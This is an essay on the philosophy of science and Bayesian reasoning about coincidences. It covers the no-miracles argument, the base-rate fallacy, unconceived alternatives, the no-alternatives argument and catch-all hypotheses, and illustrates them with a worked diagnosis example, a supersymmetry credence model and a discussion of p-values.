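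Earman and Salmon describe two episodes that show how this policy can work out. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newtonian mechanics predicted, astronomers kept the theory and supposed that there was an unknown planet, and they soon observed Neptune. They tried the same explanation when Mercury strayed from its predicted orbit, but it failed. Newtonian mechanics had an excellent record in both cases, but the correct explanation for Mercury turned out to be general relativity, which nobody had yet formulated.

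Meehl's principle is reasonable advice about which theories to keep working on, because a theory worth pursuing only has to do better than its known competitors. Using it to judge whether a theory is true requires knowing how probable the observations would be if the theory were false. Calling the observations a damn strange coincidence assumes that this probability is low, but the probability depends partly on the likelihood of the catch-all hypothesis, which Salmon himself considered intractable.

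### The no-miracles argument

Philosophers have applied the same reasoning to science as a whole. Scientific realism is roughly the view that well-confirmed scientific theories are typically approximately true. Its main support is the no-miracles argument, according to which the predictive success of science would be a miracle, or a cosmic coincidence, if such theories were not typically approximately true. Nyström (2025), in *How to estimate the success chance of a scientific theory?*, states the argument in terms of probabilities. Let T mean that a theory is approximately true, and S that it is predictively successful. The realist assumes that P(S|T) is high and that P(S|not-T) is below some small number k, and infers that P(T|S) is high.

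In 2000 the philosopher Colin Howson objected that this inference commits the base rate fallacy, the mistake of ignoring how common something is. As with the HIV test, if only one theory in a thousand is approximately true and 5% of the false ones succeed, a successful theory has only about a 2% chance of being approximately true, even if all the true ones succeed. The realist could avoid this result by assuming a higher base rate, but realists and their opponents disagree about how probable it is that a theory is true.

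P. D. Magnus and Craig Callender endorsed the objection in 2004. They also thought it impossible to find the base rate from history, because nobody can count, or even fairly sample, all the theories scientists have considered. An abstract titled *The No-Miracles Argument Does Not Commit the Base-Rate Neglect Fallacy* replies that people commit the fallacy only if they have access to the base rate and ignore it. That may be the right definition of the fallacy, but without a base rate the realist still can't calculate how probable it is that a successful theory is true.

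Dawid and Hartmann (2017), in *The No Miracles Argument without the Base Rate Fallacy*, argue that Howson's objection applies to only one version of the argument. That version begins with a single successful theory. Theirs begins with how often the theories in a field succeed, and uses this rate as an estimate of P(S) for a new theory in the same field. As Nyström explains, the base rate then has a lower limit:

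P(S) = P(S|T) × P(T) + P(S|not-T) × P(not-T)

The first product can't exceed P(T), and the second can't exceed k. It follows that:

P(T) ≥ P(S) − k

Suppose 40% of the theories in a field have succeeded, and a false theory has at most a 5% chance of success. Then at least 35% of the theories must be approximately true. If only one in a thousand were true, only about 5% would succeed. The probability that a successful theory is approximately true is at least 1 − k/P(S), where k is the 5% limit and P(S) is the 40% success rate, so it is at least 87.5%.

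The philosopher Florian Boge doubts that past theories tell us much about a new one. He imagines a group of weather forecasters in ancient Greece who have had some success, and asks why we should expect the same of an unknown forecaster just because she also talks about the weather. Nyström answers that if we know nothing else about a new theory, we should treat it as a random pick from its field, so each success or failure in the field should change our estimate of its chance of success. A critic who thinks the new theory is different should say how. This seems right, although the estimate will be very rough if the field has few theories or no clear boundaries.

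Boge also objects that many successful theories contradict one another. Suppose a field's theories fall into five equally large groups, and no two groups can both be right. The base rate is then at most 20%. If 40% of the theories succeed, at least a quarter of the false ones must succeed, and a successful theory has at most a 50% chance of being true. Nyström accepts this reasoning but thinks such a case would be evidence against a small k rather than a reason to distrust the success rate.

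Dawid and Hartmann accept that realists still have to justify a small k, meaning the assumption that false theories rarely succeed. A field's record of successes can't justify it, because the record doesn't show which of the successful theories are true. If 40% of a field's theories succeed, it could be that 40% are true and only those succeed, or that none are true and 40% of false theories succeed. Dawid and Hartmann therefore answer Howson's objection about the base rate, but they leave the small k as an assumption.

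The best-known evidence against a small k is the pessimistic meta-induction, which the philosopher Larry Laudan published in 1981. Its proponents argue from the history of science that theories can be quite successful and still be completely false. The dispute depends partly on what counts as approximately true. Newtonian mechanics is false, but Salmon notes that general relativity corrects its prediction of the Earth's orbit by only 3.8 seconds of arc per century. A realist can call Newtonian mechanics approximately true because it is this accurate, but a critic can reply that Newton was wrong about what gravity is.

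### The best of a bad lot

Realists often defend their view with inference to the best explanation, the practice of believing whichever available hypothesis best explains the evidence. Van Fraassen objects that the best available hypothesis may be only the best of a bad lot. Before we believe it, we need a reason to think that the true explanation is probably among those we have considered, and comparing them can't give us that reason.

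Salmon's account of early astronomy, which he admits is unhistorical, illustrates the problem. Galileo's telescope showed that Venus goes through phases ranging from a thin crescent to an almost full disk. This was certain to happen in Copernicus's system, which put the sun at the center, and impossible in Ptolemy's, which put the Earth there. If these had been the only two systems, the phases of Venus would have proved Copernicus right.

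But Tycho Brahe had proposed a third system, in which the sun circles the Earth and the other planets circle the sun. It predicts the same phases of Venus. It also explains why astronomers saw no yearly shift in the positions of the stars, which Copernicus could explain only by supposing that the stars were extremely far away. Salmon thinks that Tycho's was clearly the best available theory until Newton. It was false, so someone who believed the best available explanation would have been wrong even if they had considered Tycho's system.

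Scientists don't pick their hypotheses at random. Shimony argued that the record of science justifies giving any hypothesis that serious scientists seriously propose some chance of being right. But inference to the best explanation requires something much stronger, that the truth be among the hypotheses being considered more often than not.

The philosopher Kyle Stanford argues that in fundamental science, the true theory is usually not among those scientists have considered. He says scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that later scientists accepted, even though the existing evidence supported those theories as well as the ones accepted at the time. He concludes that many of today's theories probably have unconceived alternatives too. Stanford's argument is about theorists' failure to imagine alternatives, whereas Laudan's is about theories that turned out to be false.

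If Stanford is right, we may not need to know the catch-all's likelihood. Suppose we found 20 past disputes similar to a present one, and in 12 of them nobody had listed the correct answer. This would suggest about a 60% chance that the correct answer is missing from the present list. We would be estimating the catch-all's posterior directly from its past frequency, just as a laboratory can measure its false positive rate without knowing what causes the false positives.

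Choosing the past cases is difficult. Historians remember the great revolutions better than the many questions that scientists answered correctly the first time, such as why Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit. A reviewer whom Nyström cites suggests that newer theories may also be more likely to succeed than older ones, because science progresses. Nobody knows which of today's theories are wrong, so the recent part of the record is missing.

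Anjan Chakravartty called Stanford's argument a red herring. Magnus (2009) disagrees in *Inductions, red herrings, and the best explanation*, and thinks unconceived alternatives reveal something important about science and explain its failures better than Laudan's argument does. The history of science seems to support a high prior for the catch-all in fundamental physics, where theories have been replaced several times. It is much less informative about a restaurant kitchen or a DNA match, because we already know most of what commonly goes wrong in those cases.

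### When a search finds no alternative

People often defend an explanation by saying that nobody has come up with a better one. In *The No Alternatives Argument*, Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014) show that this failure to find an alternative can be legitimate evidence for the explanation. They were interested in theories, such as string theory, that physicists have trusted without being able to test directly. Since the 1980s, for example, particle physicists had strongly believed in the Higgs mechanism, largely because they thought no other approach could account for the data. They expected to find evidence of it at the Large Hadron Collider, and in 2012 they announced they had found a Higgs particle.

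Dawid and colleagues try to show only that a theory is empirically adequate, meaning that it agrees with all past and future observations, and not that it is true. They count two theories with the same predictions as one, because otherwise anyone could invent endless alternatives that no observation could distinguish. Their evidence is that scientists have looked hard for an alternative and found none. This could be because few alternatives exist, or because the problem is too difficult for the scientists.

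Their proof needs five conditions:

- Once we know how many alternatives exist, the failed search tells us nothing more about whether the theory is adequate.
- The difficulty of the problem is independent of the number of alternatives.
- A larger number of alternatives never makes a failed search more probable, and a harder problem never makes it less probable.
- A larger number of alternatives never makes it more probable that the theory is adequate.
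- For at least two possible numbers of alternatives, the smaller number makes both a failed search and the adequacy of the theory strictly more probable.

If all five conditions hold, the failed search for alternatives raises the probability that the theory is adequate. The failure makes it more likely that few alternatives exist, and if there are few, scientists are more likely to have found the right one. The result holds even for someone who thinks there may be infinitely many alternatives, provided they aren't certain of it.

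Failing to find alternatives to a theory may raise its probability only slightly. Suppose there are equally likely to be few alternatives or many, and the theory has an 80% chance of being adequate if there are few and a 10% chance if there are many. Its initial probability is then 45%. Suppose also that the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard, however many alternatives there are. If there are few, a search has a 90% chance of finding none. If there are many, it has a 10% chance of finding none when the problem is easy and a 90% chance when it is hard, which averages to 50%. Finding none therefore raises the theory's probability from 45% to about 55%.

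With these numbers, a failed search raises the probability of the theory from 45% to 55%, but it raises the probability that the problem is hard from 50% to 64%. The theory's probability would rise to 73% if we knew the problem was easy, but it would stay at 45% if we knew the problem was hard, because the search would probably have failed anyway. Dawid and colleagues recognize this weakness. They say the argument succeeds only if the failed search supports the theory more than it supports the claim that the problem is too complicated for current science, and they can't prove that in general.

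The second condition is also doubtful, since a problem that allows many solutions may be easier for that reason. Herzberg (2014), in *A note on "The no alternatives argument"*, discusses this assumption and proves a more general version of the theorem. Tushar Menon objects instead that the argument has a significant effect only if the priors for the number of alternatives are implausible. *Does the No Alternatives Argument Need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?* replies that the necessary priors are plausible in a successful research field.

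Dawid and colleagues suggest a way to find such priors. If similar theories in a field have often made correct predictions, there were probably few alternatives to them, since scientists would otherwise have been unlikely to choose the right ones so often. We can then assume that a new theory of the same kind also has few alternatives. They note that this resembles the no-miracles argument. It also has the same weakness, which is that false theories may make correct predictions for a long time.

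van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.'s no alternatives argument*, argues that the proof begs the question against empiricists, who think that only observations of what a theory describes can support it. An empiricist can reject the assumption that the number of alternatives connects a failed search to the theory's future success. For everyday coincidences, that assumption seems reasonable. If a competent engineer has spent a week looking for a fault in a machine and found none, it is more probable that the machine has no fault.

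How much a failed search counts depends on how likely it was to find an alternative if there was one. The inspector thought of contaminated strips only after the fifth dish, so her failure to think of them earlier was poor evidence that the strips were clean. An audience's failure to explain a magic trick is even weaker evidence that it has no ordinary explanation, because magicians choose tricks that audiences won't work out.

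## How to update beliefs when the list of hypotheses is incomplete

A doctor thinks a patient probably has one of two diseases. She gives disease A a prior of 0.6 and disease B a prior of 0.3, and keeps the other 0.1 for the catch-all, which here means any disease not on her list. The patient then develops a rash, which appears in 2% of people with A and 10% of people with B. The next day a colleague tells her about disease C, a newly described disease that causes the rash in 90% of patients. She decides that C should have had a prior of 0.04 and takes this from the catch-all, which leaves 0.06 in the catch-all.

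Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.012 for A, 0.03 for B and 0.036 for C. She can't do the same for the remaining prior of 0.06, because she doesn't know how often unidentified diseases cause this rash. Philosophers, statisticians and economists have proposed several ways to reason without that likelihood.

### Comparing only the hypotheses on the list

Salmon proposes that we stop asking how probable a single theory is and only compare theories with each other. P(E) then cancels, as in the odds form of Bayes' theorem, but here the catch-all disappears as well:

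P(B|E) / P(A|E) = [P(E|B) / P(E|A)] × [P(B) / P(A)]

The doctor multiplies the likelihood ratio of 5 by the prior ratio of 1/2 and finds that B is now 2.5 times as probable as A. The same calculation for C and B shows that C is 1.2 times as probable as B. Hearing about C doesn't change the comparison between A and B, so she doesn't need to redo it.

Salmon wanted to bring logical empiricists closer to followers of Thomas Kuhn, whose *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* had divided philosophers of science for 25 years. Kuhn thought that scientists' judgments of plausibility lay outside the logic of science. In Salmon's equation, these judgments are the priors. Two scientists may disagree about the priors, but each can use the equation to calculate how strong the evidence must be to reverse their preference. Someone who finds A 100 times as plausible as B needs a likelihood ratio above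 100 in B's favor before preferring B.

Likelihoodists also leave out the priors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Inductive Logic* describes likelihoodism as a family of views on which we should ask only whether the evidence supports one hypothesis over another, and only when the likelihoods are completely objective. It names the geneticist Anthony Edwards and Richard Royall, whose card and urn examples Sober and Titelbaum use, as prominent likelihoodists. In the doctor's case, the rash favors B over A by 5 to 1, C over B by 9 to 1, and C over A by 45 to 1.

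Likelihoods have an advantage over probabilities when the list of hypotheses is incomplete. Barnard's *The “catch-all” factor* (2015), an excerpt from his 1962 exchange with Savage, points out that probabilities must add up to one and likelihoods need not. Giving a new hypothesis some probability means reducing the probability assigned elsewhere, but giving it a likelihood leaves the other likelihoods unchanged. The doctor's three likelihoods add up to 1.02, which is not a problem.

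The better supported of two hypotheses may still be improbable. The rash favors C over the other two diseases, by 9 to 1 and 45 to 1, but C has at most a 46% chance of being the right diagnosis. Error Statistics' *BREAKING THE (Royall) LAW! (of likelihood) (C)* (2014), a post on Mayo's blog, objects that a comparison doesn't tell us whether we have evidence for or against either hypothesis. Royall accepted this. He wrote that observations have "no valid interpretation as evidence in relation to the single hypothesis H." In his view, we can use likelihoods to interpret the evidence, but we can't decide what to believe or do from likelihoods alone.

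That answer protects likelihoodism by making it less useful, since most people look at evidence to learn what to believe. Greg Gandenberger argued in 2016 that likelihoodism is too restrictive to guide belief. Tokhadze (2022), in *Likelihoodism and Guidance for Belief*, replies that a broadly likelihoodist view can guide comparative beliefs, such as the belief that one hypothesis is more probable than another, even when nobody has well-grounded priors.

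The doctor's case shows that this reply still depends on an assumption about priors. The rash favors C over B by 9 to 1, and after the rash is observed, C is slightly more probable than B. But if C's prior had been 0.03 instead of 0.04, B would have been more probable, with the same likelihoods. Anyone who concludes from the 9 to 1 ratio that C is more probable must therefore assume that B was less than nine times as probable as C before the rash was observed. That may be a much weaker assumption than a pair of exact priors, and it is sometimes easy to defend.

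The philosopher Branden Fitelson disputes the likelihoodists' rule, the Law of Likelihood, even as an account of which hypothesis the evidence favors. Someone draws a card from an ordinary deck and tells us that it is a spade. The card is certain to be a spade if it is the ace of spades, but the probability is only 1/2 if we suppose just that it is black. Under the Law of Likelihood, the evidence therefore favors "ace of spades" over "black" by 2 to 1. That seems wrong, because a spade must be black but has only a 1 in 13 chance of being the ace.

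A likelihoodist can reply that the law applies only to hypotheses that exclude each other, which these don't, because the ace of spades is a black card. Fitelson also considers a weaker law, which requires the evidence to be more probable if the first hypothesis is true than if the second is true, and no more probable if the first is false than if the second is false. The card example fails the second condition, because a card that isn't the ace of spades has a 12/51 chance of being a spade, while a card that isn't black has no chance of being one.

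With a deck of cards we know every possibility, so the extra condition causes no difficulty. With diseases it reintroduces the catch-all, because "not C" includes every disease that nobody has identified. The rash favors C over B on the weaker law too, however probable the rash is under the unidentified diseases. In other cases the result can depend on those unknown probabilities, and then we can't use the weaker law to decide which hypothesis the evidence favors.

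### A catch-all without a number

People who want more than comparisons can keep the catch-all in the calculation without giving it a definite probability. Shimony suggested this in 1970 as part of his tempered personalism, in which people may choose their own priors but must stay open to theories they haven't considered. Including the catch-all is one way to follow what the statistician Dennis Lindley called Cromwell's rule, which reserves priors of 0 and 1 for logical falsehoods and logical truths.

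The philosopher John Earman wrote in 1992 that a new theory is "shaven off" the catch-all hypothesis, so it takes some of the catch-all's probability and leaves the priors of the older theories unchanged. The doctor did this when she took 0.04 for C from the 0.1 she had originally given the catch-all.

Earman had two doubts about shaving off. First, later theories start with lower and lower probabilities. Suppose that each new theory takes 40% of whatever the catch-all has left. The first gets 0.04 and the second 0.024, but the tenth gets only about 0.0004. The tenth would need evidence a hundred times as strong as the first needed to reach the same odds against A, only because nine other theories were proposed earlier. Second, shaving off doesn't describe a scientific revolution, in which a radically new theory can change how scientists think about all the old ones.

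Wenmackers and Romeijn use shaving off in a theory they call open-minded Bayesianism. They avoid the first doubt by leaving the size of the catch-all unspecified. An explicitly formulated hypothesis assigns definite probabilities to the evidence, and they treat the catch-all as the set of all other ways of assigning such probabilities, without weighting them.

In the "vocal" version of the theory, symbols stand in for the catch-all's missing prior and likelihood. Let t be the prior of the catch-all. The doctor's original priors for A and B are then two thirds and one third of whatever is left:

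P(A) = 2/3 × (1 − t) and P(B) = 1/3 × (1 − t)

After the rash, the posteriors of A and B depend on two unknowns, the catch-all's prior t and its likelihood. Both cancel in the ratio of the posteriors, so B is still 2.5 times as probable as A. When C is added to the list, t splits into a prior for C and a smaller unknown prior for the remaining catch-all.

The "silent" version doesn't mention the catch-all. Every probability depends on the supposition that the truth is somewhere on the list. Before the rash, the doctor gives A two thirds and B one third, and after the rash she gives them 2/7 and 5/7, or about 29% and 71%. When C joins the list, she chooses a probability for it and shrinks the others in proportion:

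new probability of A = (1 − new probability of C) × old probability of A

If she gives C the 6/13 that follows from her figures, A drops to 2/13 and B to 5/13, which keeps their ratio at 2 to 5. The theory uses Bayes' theorem to update beliefs on new evidence. Its second rule, for new hypotheses, is to keep the ratios among the old ones unchanged.

The silent version is simpler but gives her too much freedom. It doesn't require her to give C a probability of 6/13, so she could choose 5% without taking the rash into account. Wenmackers and Romeijn therefore recommend a mixture. The doctor stays silent as long as her list stays the same. When she adds a hypothesis, she briefly becomes vocal to decide what prior it should have had before the evidence, and calculates its posterior from that.

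The vocal approach also offers an answer to the problem of old evidence, which the philosopher Clark Glymour raised in 1980. The doctor already knows about the rash when she hears of C, so the rash has probability 1 for her, and by Bayes' theorem it can no longer change the probability of anything. But the rash is clearly a reason to suspect C. The doctor therefore goes back and asks what she would have thought if C had been on her list from the start.

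If the doctor sets a prior for C after seeing the rash, she may make it generous because she already knows how well C explains the rash. Every hypothesis built to fit the data is open to this abuse. Wenmackers and Romeijn are not concerned and say that she can use base rates or other objective information. This is good advice for a disease, because she can look up how common it is, but a new theory in fundamental physics has no such base rate.

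A more serious objection is that the doctor can't use the theory to work out what to believe. The silent version gives her only probabilities that are conditional on her list being complete, and in the vocal version every posterior contains an unknown. Wenmackers and Romeijn accept this. They say that making room for new theories means leaving part of the probability assignment unspecified, so the model can only describe conditional belief.

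How much she gives up depends on what she leaves open. If she fixes 0.06 as the prior of the remaining catch-all and leaves only its likelihood open, the posterior of C is:

0.036 / (0.078 + 0.06 × x)

Here x is the probability of the rash if the patient has an unidentified disease. The posterior is between 26% and 46%, depending on x. If she also leaves the prior open, the posterior can be anywhere from almost zero to 46%. A catch-all with an open prior always has probability left for new theories. This answers Earman's first doubt, but it also means she can never be sure that C has any substantial probability.

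Wenmackers and Romeijn's model covers new theories about a fixed range of possible observations. If a scientific revolution also changes what scientists can observe or measure, that range has to change, and they leave that as an open problem.

### When a new possibility changes the old odds

Economists arrived at the same rule by studying choice. In 2013 Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a model of a person who discovers new actions or new consequences of actions, and whose beliefs are inferred from the bets they prefer. Under its central rule, which they called reverse Bayesianism, adding new possibilities leaves the ratios between the probabilities of the old ones unchanged. Ordinary updating also preserves these ratios among the possibilities that remain, but it removes possibilities instead of adding them.

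In the original model, people don't suspect that they have missed anything. The doctor would begin with a probability of two thirds for A and one third for B, and would assign some to C only after hearing about it. In later work, Karni and Vierø allowed for people who know they may be unaware of some possibilities, which brings the model closer to one with a catch-all. In both versions, the odds between A and B stay the same.

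The philosophers Katie Steele and H. Orri Stefánsson argue that these odds sometimes ought to change. In one of their cases, you see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when your partner claimed to be working late. You conclude that the two are having an affair rather than just being good friends. Then somebody suggests that they might be planning a surprise party for your birthday, which hadn't occurred to you. An affair now seems less probable compared with friendship, although you have learned nothing new about what either of them did.

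Friendship becomes more probable because the party is part of that hypothesis rather than a rival to it. Good friends might plan a party, which would explain the lie and the visit. "They are just friends" was a composite hypothesis, and you had underestimated its likelihood because you had overlooked this part of it.

The same thing could happen to the doctor. Suppose C turns out to be an unusual form of B. The familiar form contributes 0.03 and the new one 0.036, so she should raise the odds of B over A from 5:2 to 11:2 rather than keep the old ratio.

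In another of Steele and Stefánsson's cases, someone is guessing whether a foreign film will be a thriller or a comedy and realizes that the difficulty of the language also matters. This person expects the cinema to pick films with simple language and associates simple language with thrillers, so a thriller now seems more probable. Language difficulty divides both hypotheses, and thinking about it brings to mind a reason for preferring one.

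For a medical version, suppose that people catch C from tick bites. The doctor hadn't thought about ticks, but now she remembers that they also spread B and that the patient mentioned a camping trip. She knew both facts before but hadn't seen that they mattered. If she changes the priors of A and B to 0.5 and 0.4 and leaves the rest alone, the products become 0.01 for A, 0.04 for B and 0.036 for C, which makes B the most probable disease on the list. With the old ratio between the priors of A and B, it would have been C.

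A defender of reverse Bayesianism could divide this change into two steps. The doctor first adds C and keeps the ratio between A and B, then updates on the camping trip as she would on any other evidence. This gives the right answer, but the defense is doubtful because she didn't learn about the trip today, so the second step isn't ordinary updating. And if every change in the old odds counts as a separate second step, the rule can never be wrong, but people also can't use it to work out what to believe after they think of a new hypothesis.

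Wenmackers and Romeijn's second rule also preserves the old ratios, so Steele and Stefánsson's tick case, in which the priors changed, is a problem for it too. The party case isn't, because Wenmackers and Romeijn's framework fixes the likelihood of each listed hypothesis and requires a new theory to come from outside all of them. Preserving the ratios is a good default for someone who hears of a new hypothesis that excludes all the old ones. But the doctor should ask whether the new disease could be a form of an old one, and whether it reminds her of something she had overlooked.

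### Giving unknown explanations a probability

Someone who needs an overall probability, for instance to decide whether a theory deserves another decade of research, can estimate the probability that an unknown explanation exists and include it in the calculation. *A Bayesian Model of Credence in Low Energy Supersymmetry* (Dawid and Wells, 2024) does this for a well-known disappointment in physics.

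Supersymmetry is the hypothesis that every known kind of particle has a partner whose spin differs by half a unit. If the partners had the same masses as the known particles, physicists would have found them long ago, so any that exist must be heavier. Low-energy supersymmetry is the version in which they aren't very much heavier. From the late 1980s many physicists expected colliders to find the partners, but neither LEP2 nor its successor, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), has found any.

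Dawid and Wells combine low-energy supersymmetry with grand unification, the idea that the electromagnetic, weak and strong forces are parts of a single force at very high energies. The four basic hypotheses are then low-energy supersymmetry alone, grand unification alone, both, or neither. One of the four must be true, so there is no separate catch-all hypothesis. Unknown theories enter the model as unknown explanations for particular pieces of evidence.

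The model uses six pieces of evidence:

- The known particles fit the patterns that grand unification requires.
- The strengths of the three forces, extrapolated to high energies, nearly meet.
- The energy scale of the weak force is 16 orders of magnitude below the Planck scale, where gravity becomes strong.
- Nobody has seen a proton decay.
- The Higgs boson has a mass below 150 GeV.
- LEP2 and the LHC have found no sign of supersymmetry.

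Some of the likelihoods come from rough calculations. For the particle patterns, Dawid and Wells kept the known particles but varied one of their charges. They found 62 consistent sets of charges, two of which fit the patterns of grand unification, so they put the probability of the fit without grand unification at 2/62, or about 3%. For the strengths of the forces, they estimate that randomly chosen values would come close enough to meeting less than 0.5% of the time, and they use 0.1% in the model. Other likelihoods are judgments, such as the 0.5 probability that the LHC would fail to find supersymmetry if supersymmetry is correct.

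For each of four pieces of evidence (the particle patterns, the strengths of the forces, the separation of scales and the Higgs mass), the model adds a possible further explanation that would make the evidence certain. A fifth addition covers a dispute about method. Supersymmetry makes the large separation of scales less surprising, but only if the two scales should be expected to lie close together without a special reason to separate them. Some physicists reject that expectation, so the fifth addition makes the separation much less improbable without explaining it. Each of the four basic hypotheses can be combined with any selection of the five additions, including none, which gives 4 × 32 = 128 theories.

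Dawid and Wells then choose priors for four imaginary physicists. They think a new theory with no serious problems and no special support deserves a prior of 1% to 3%. Physicists A and B start at 2.5%, so they believe about one in forty theories that look this promising turns out to agree with the data in its domain. Hard-to-model considerations, such as the theory's elegance and the evidence for dark matter, raise this to 10%.

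A and B differ only in their views about alternatives to the two theories. B assigns 2.5% to an unknown explanation of the particle patterns, the same as to a new theory, and A, the optimist, assigns half that. C, the pessimist, starts with lower priors for the theories and higher ones for unknown explanations. B* is like B but shares C's doubts about the argument from the scales. "Before" in the table means before LEP2 and the LHC.

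| Physicist | Prior for supersymmetry | Unknown explanation of the particle patterns | Supersymmetry before | Supersymmetry after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 1.25% | 82% | 61% |
| B | 10% | 2.5% | 69% | 54% |
| B* | 10% | 2.5% | 63% | 54% |
| C | 5% | 5% | 22% | 19% |

Even the pessimist's probability for supersymmetry more than quadruples on the evidence available before the LHC. Most of the support comes through grand unification. The particle patterns and the way the forces' strengths meet make grand unification probable (83% for B), and the strengths meet much more precisely if supersymmetry is also true.

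The failure to find supersymmetry then has less effect than many physicists' disappointment suggests. The later calculation leaves out the separation of scales, because the versions of supersymmetry that survive the LHC don't explain it. That seems right, since counting both the separation and the null result would give the theory credit for an explanation that only its refuted versions offer. For physicist A, losing this argument accounts for about 17 points of the drop of 21 percentage points. The null result accounts for only about four, because the low mass of the Higgs boson, which supersymmetry had predicted, offsets much of its effect.

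The small probabilities given to unknown explanations largely replace the missing likelihood. If neither theory is true, the meeting of the forces has a probability of one in a thousand by chance, but about 2.5% once B includes an unknown explanation. B's likelihood can't fall below that, however improbable the coincidence is by chance. Dawid and Wells draw this conclusion about the separation of scales. They think it is seldom wise to give an unknown explanation less than a 1% chance, so it hardly matters whether the coincidence is one in 10^4 or one in 10^16. Laboratory errors limit the strength of a DNA match in the same way.

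But nobody has measured the 2.5%, and the results depend heavily on it. The model's figure for supersymmetry before the LHC would drop from 69% to about 28% if B gave each unknown explanation of the first three pieces of evidence a 10% chance, and would rise to about 89% if B gave them no chance.

The model also treats the unknown explanations as independent. For B, the chance that unknown explanations exist for both the particle patterns and the meeting of the forces is 2.5% of 2.5%, or about one in 1,600. But a single unknown theory might explain both, as grand unification does. A shared explanation, like a shared error, can make two coincidences little stronger as evidence than one. If B gave one such theory a 2.5% chance instead of treating the two explanations as separate, the 69% would drop to about 29%.

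Dawid and Wells say they want to find out how physicists' general attitudes affect their conclusions, not to advertise particular values. They require each physicist to apply their own attitude consistently. Someone who takes the LHC's null result very seriously, for example, shouldn't ignore the successful prediction about the Higgs boson without a good reason. The model is more convincing for this purpose, because physicists with quite different attitudes all become less confident after the LHC results, but none has to abandon the theory.

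### Deciding what to do about the patient

The doctor can treat her remaining catch-all the same way. Suppose she guesses that 10% of unidentified diseases always cause this rash and that the others never do. The catch-all then has a likelihood of 0.1 and contributes 0.006. The table shows her results with each method. "Given the list" means assuming that the patient has A, B or C.

| Method | A | B | C | Unidentified disease |
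|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihoods only | 1 | 5 | 45 | no figure |
| Salmon's odds | 2 | 5 | 6 | no figure |
| Open-minded or reverse Bayesianism, given the list | 15.4% | 38.5% | 46.2% | no figure |
| The same, after she thinks of ticks | 11.6% | 46.5% | 41.9% | no figure |
| Likelihood of 0.1 for the catch-all | 14.3% | 35.7% | 42.9% | 7.1% |

Every method gives A, B and C the same odds of 2 to 5 to 6, except those in the likelihoodist's row and the row with the ticks. These methods differ only in whether they also give a probability that the patient has none of the three. The odds are enough for the doctor to decide which of the listed diseases to test for first, if the tests cost the same and are equally reliable.

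They are not enough if she is considering a dangerous treatment that works only against C. Suppose the treatment is worth the risk if the probability of C is above 40%. The list gives 46.2%, but that assumes nothing else could explain the rash. Using the formula with x, she can work out that C stays above 40% as long as fewer than 20% of patients with an unidentified disease get the rash. So she only needs to judge whether the likelihood for the catch-all is above or below 20%, which an experienced doctor may well be able to do. If the treatment were safer and worth giving at 25%, she wouldn't need even that judgment, because with a prior of 0.06 for the catch-all, the probability of C can't be lower than 26%.

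To reason this way, she has to give the remaining catch-all a prior of about 0.06. If she won't give it a number or an upper limit, she has no lower limit for C and can't use the calculation to decide whether to treat the patient.

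## How strong the evidence against chance can be, whatever the alternative

The doctor found limits for the probability of disease C by trying every likelihood that an unidentified disease might have. Statisticians can similarly find an upper limit on the strength of the evidence against chance without saying what the alternative is. They take a class of alternatives, find the one that makes the result most probable, and calculate its likelihood ratio against chance. No other member of the class can have a higher ratio, and neither can a composite hypothesis made up of members, because its likelihood is an average of theirs.

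The widest class of alternatives contains every hypothesis, including the sure-thing hypothesis, which makes the observed result certain. The limit on the strength of the evidence against chance is therefore 1/P(E|chance). For a hundred tosses of a coin, this limit is the same whichever sequence comes up, so we can't use it to decide which sequences should make us doubt that the coin is fair.

Suppose a coin lands heads 60 times in 100 tosses, and consider only coins with a constant probability of heads. The coin that best fits this result lands heads 60% of the time, and it makes the sequence 7.5 times as probable as a fair coin does. Whatever we believe about how biased coins tend to be, these tosses can't favor a biased coin by more than 7.5 to 1. If every bias is equally likely, the ratio is only 0.91, so 60 heads are very slight evidence that the coin is fair.

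The limit holds only for alternatives in the chosen class. If heads and tails alternate perfectly for a hundred tosses, no constant bias makes the sequence more probable than a fair coin does, so the limit for that class is 1 to 1. But the sequence would still be excellent evidence that something other than chance produced it, because a machine could easily do so.

### The best alternative for an average

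Averages of large samples approximately follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Let z be the number of standard deviations between the result and the value that chance predicts. Under chance, the height of the curve at z is proportional to exp(−z²/2), where exp(x) means e to the power x and e is about 2.718. If the true average is m standard deviations away from the value chance predicts, the height is proportional to exp(−(z − m)²/2) instead. Dividing the second by the first gives the likelihood ratio:

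exp(mz − m²/2) = exp(z²/2) × exp(−(z − m)²/2)

The last factor is never more than 1, and it equals 1 when m = z. The most favorable alternative is therefore the one whose average is exactly what we observed, and the limit is:

exp(z²/2)

When z is 1.96, the limit is 6.8. For the 60 heads, z is 2 and the formula gives 7.4, close to the exact figure of 7.5. Statisticians usually trace this limit to *Bayesian statistical inference for psychological research* (Edwards, Lindman and Savage, 1963).

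Some statisticians use the highest ratio in the class as a measure of the evidence, not just as a limit on it. Bickel (2014), in *Model fusion and multiple testing in the likelihood paradigm*, gives a scale on which 6.8 counts as moderate evidence. He also describes a problem with this measure: an exact hypothesis can never have more support than an alternative with an adjustable value. Fifty heads in a hundred tosses give a ratio of 1, because the best-fitting bias is zero. Any other number of heads counts against the fair coin, so no result can support it. If every bias is equally likely, though, 50 heads favor the fair coin by 8 to 1. Bickel's remedy is to combine the model with a more restricted one. For an argument from coincidence, it is simpler to treat the highest ratio only as a limit.

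### What a p-value can show

Researchers more often report a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one they observed if chance is the right explanation. For the 60 heads, it is the probability that a fair coin gives at least 60 heads or at most 40, which is 5.7%. By convention, many researchers call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. For a normally distributed average, the p-value is 0.05 when z is 1.96, counting deviations in both directions.

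A p-value of 0.05 gives odds of at most 6.8 to 1 against chance, however the alternatives are averaged, although it sounds like about 20 to 1. Sellke, Bayarri and Berger (2001), in *Calibration of p Values for Testing Precise Null Hypotheses*, explain the difference with a simulation of many drug trials in which half the drugs have a negligible effect. At least 23% of the drugs with a p-value close to 0.05 are ineffective, and typically near 50% are. For p-values close to 0.01, at least 7% are ineffective, and typically about 15%.

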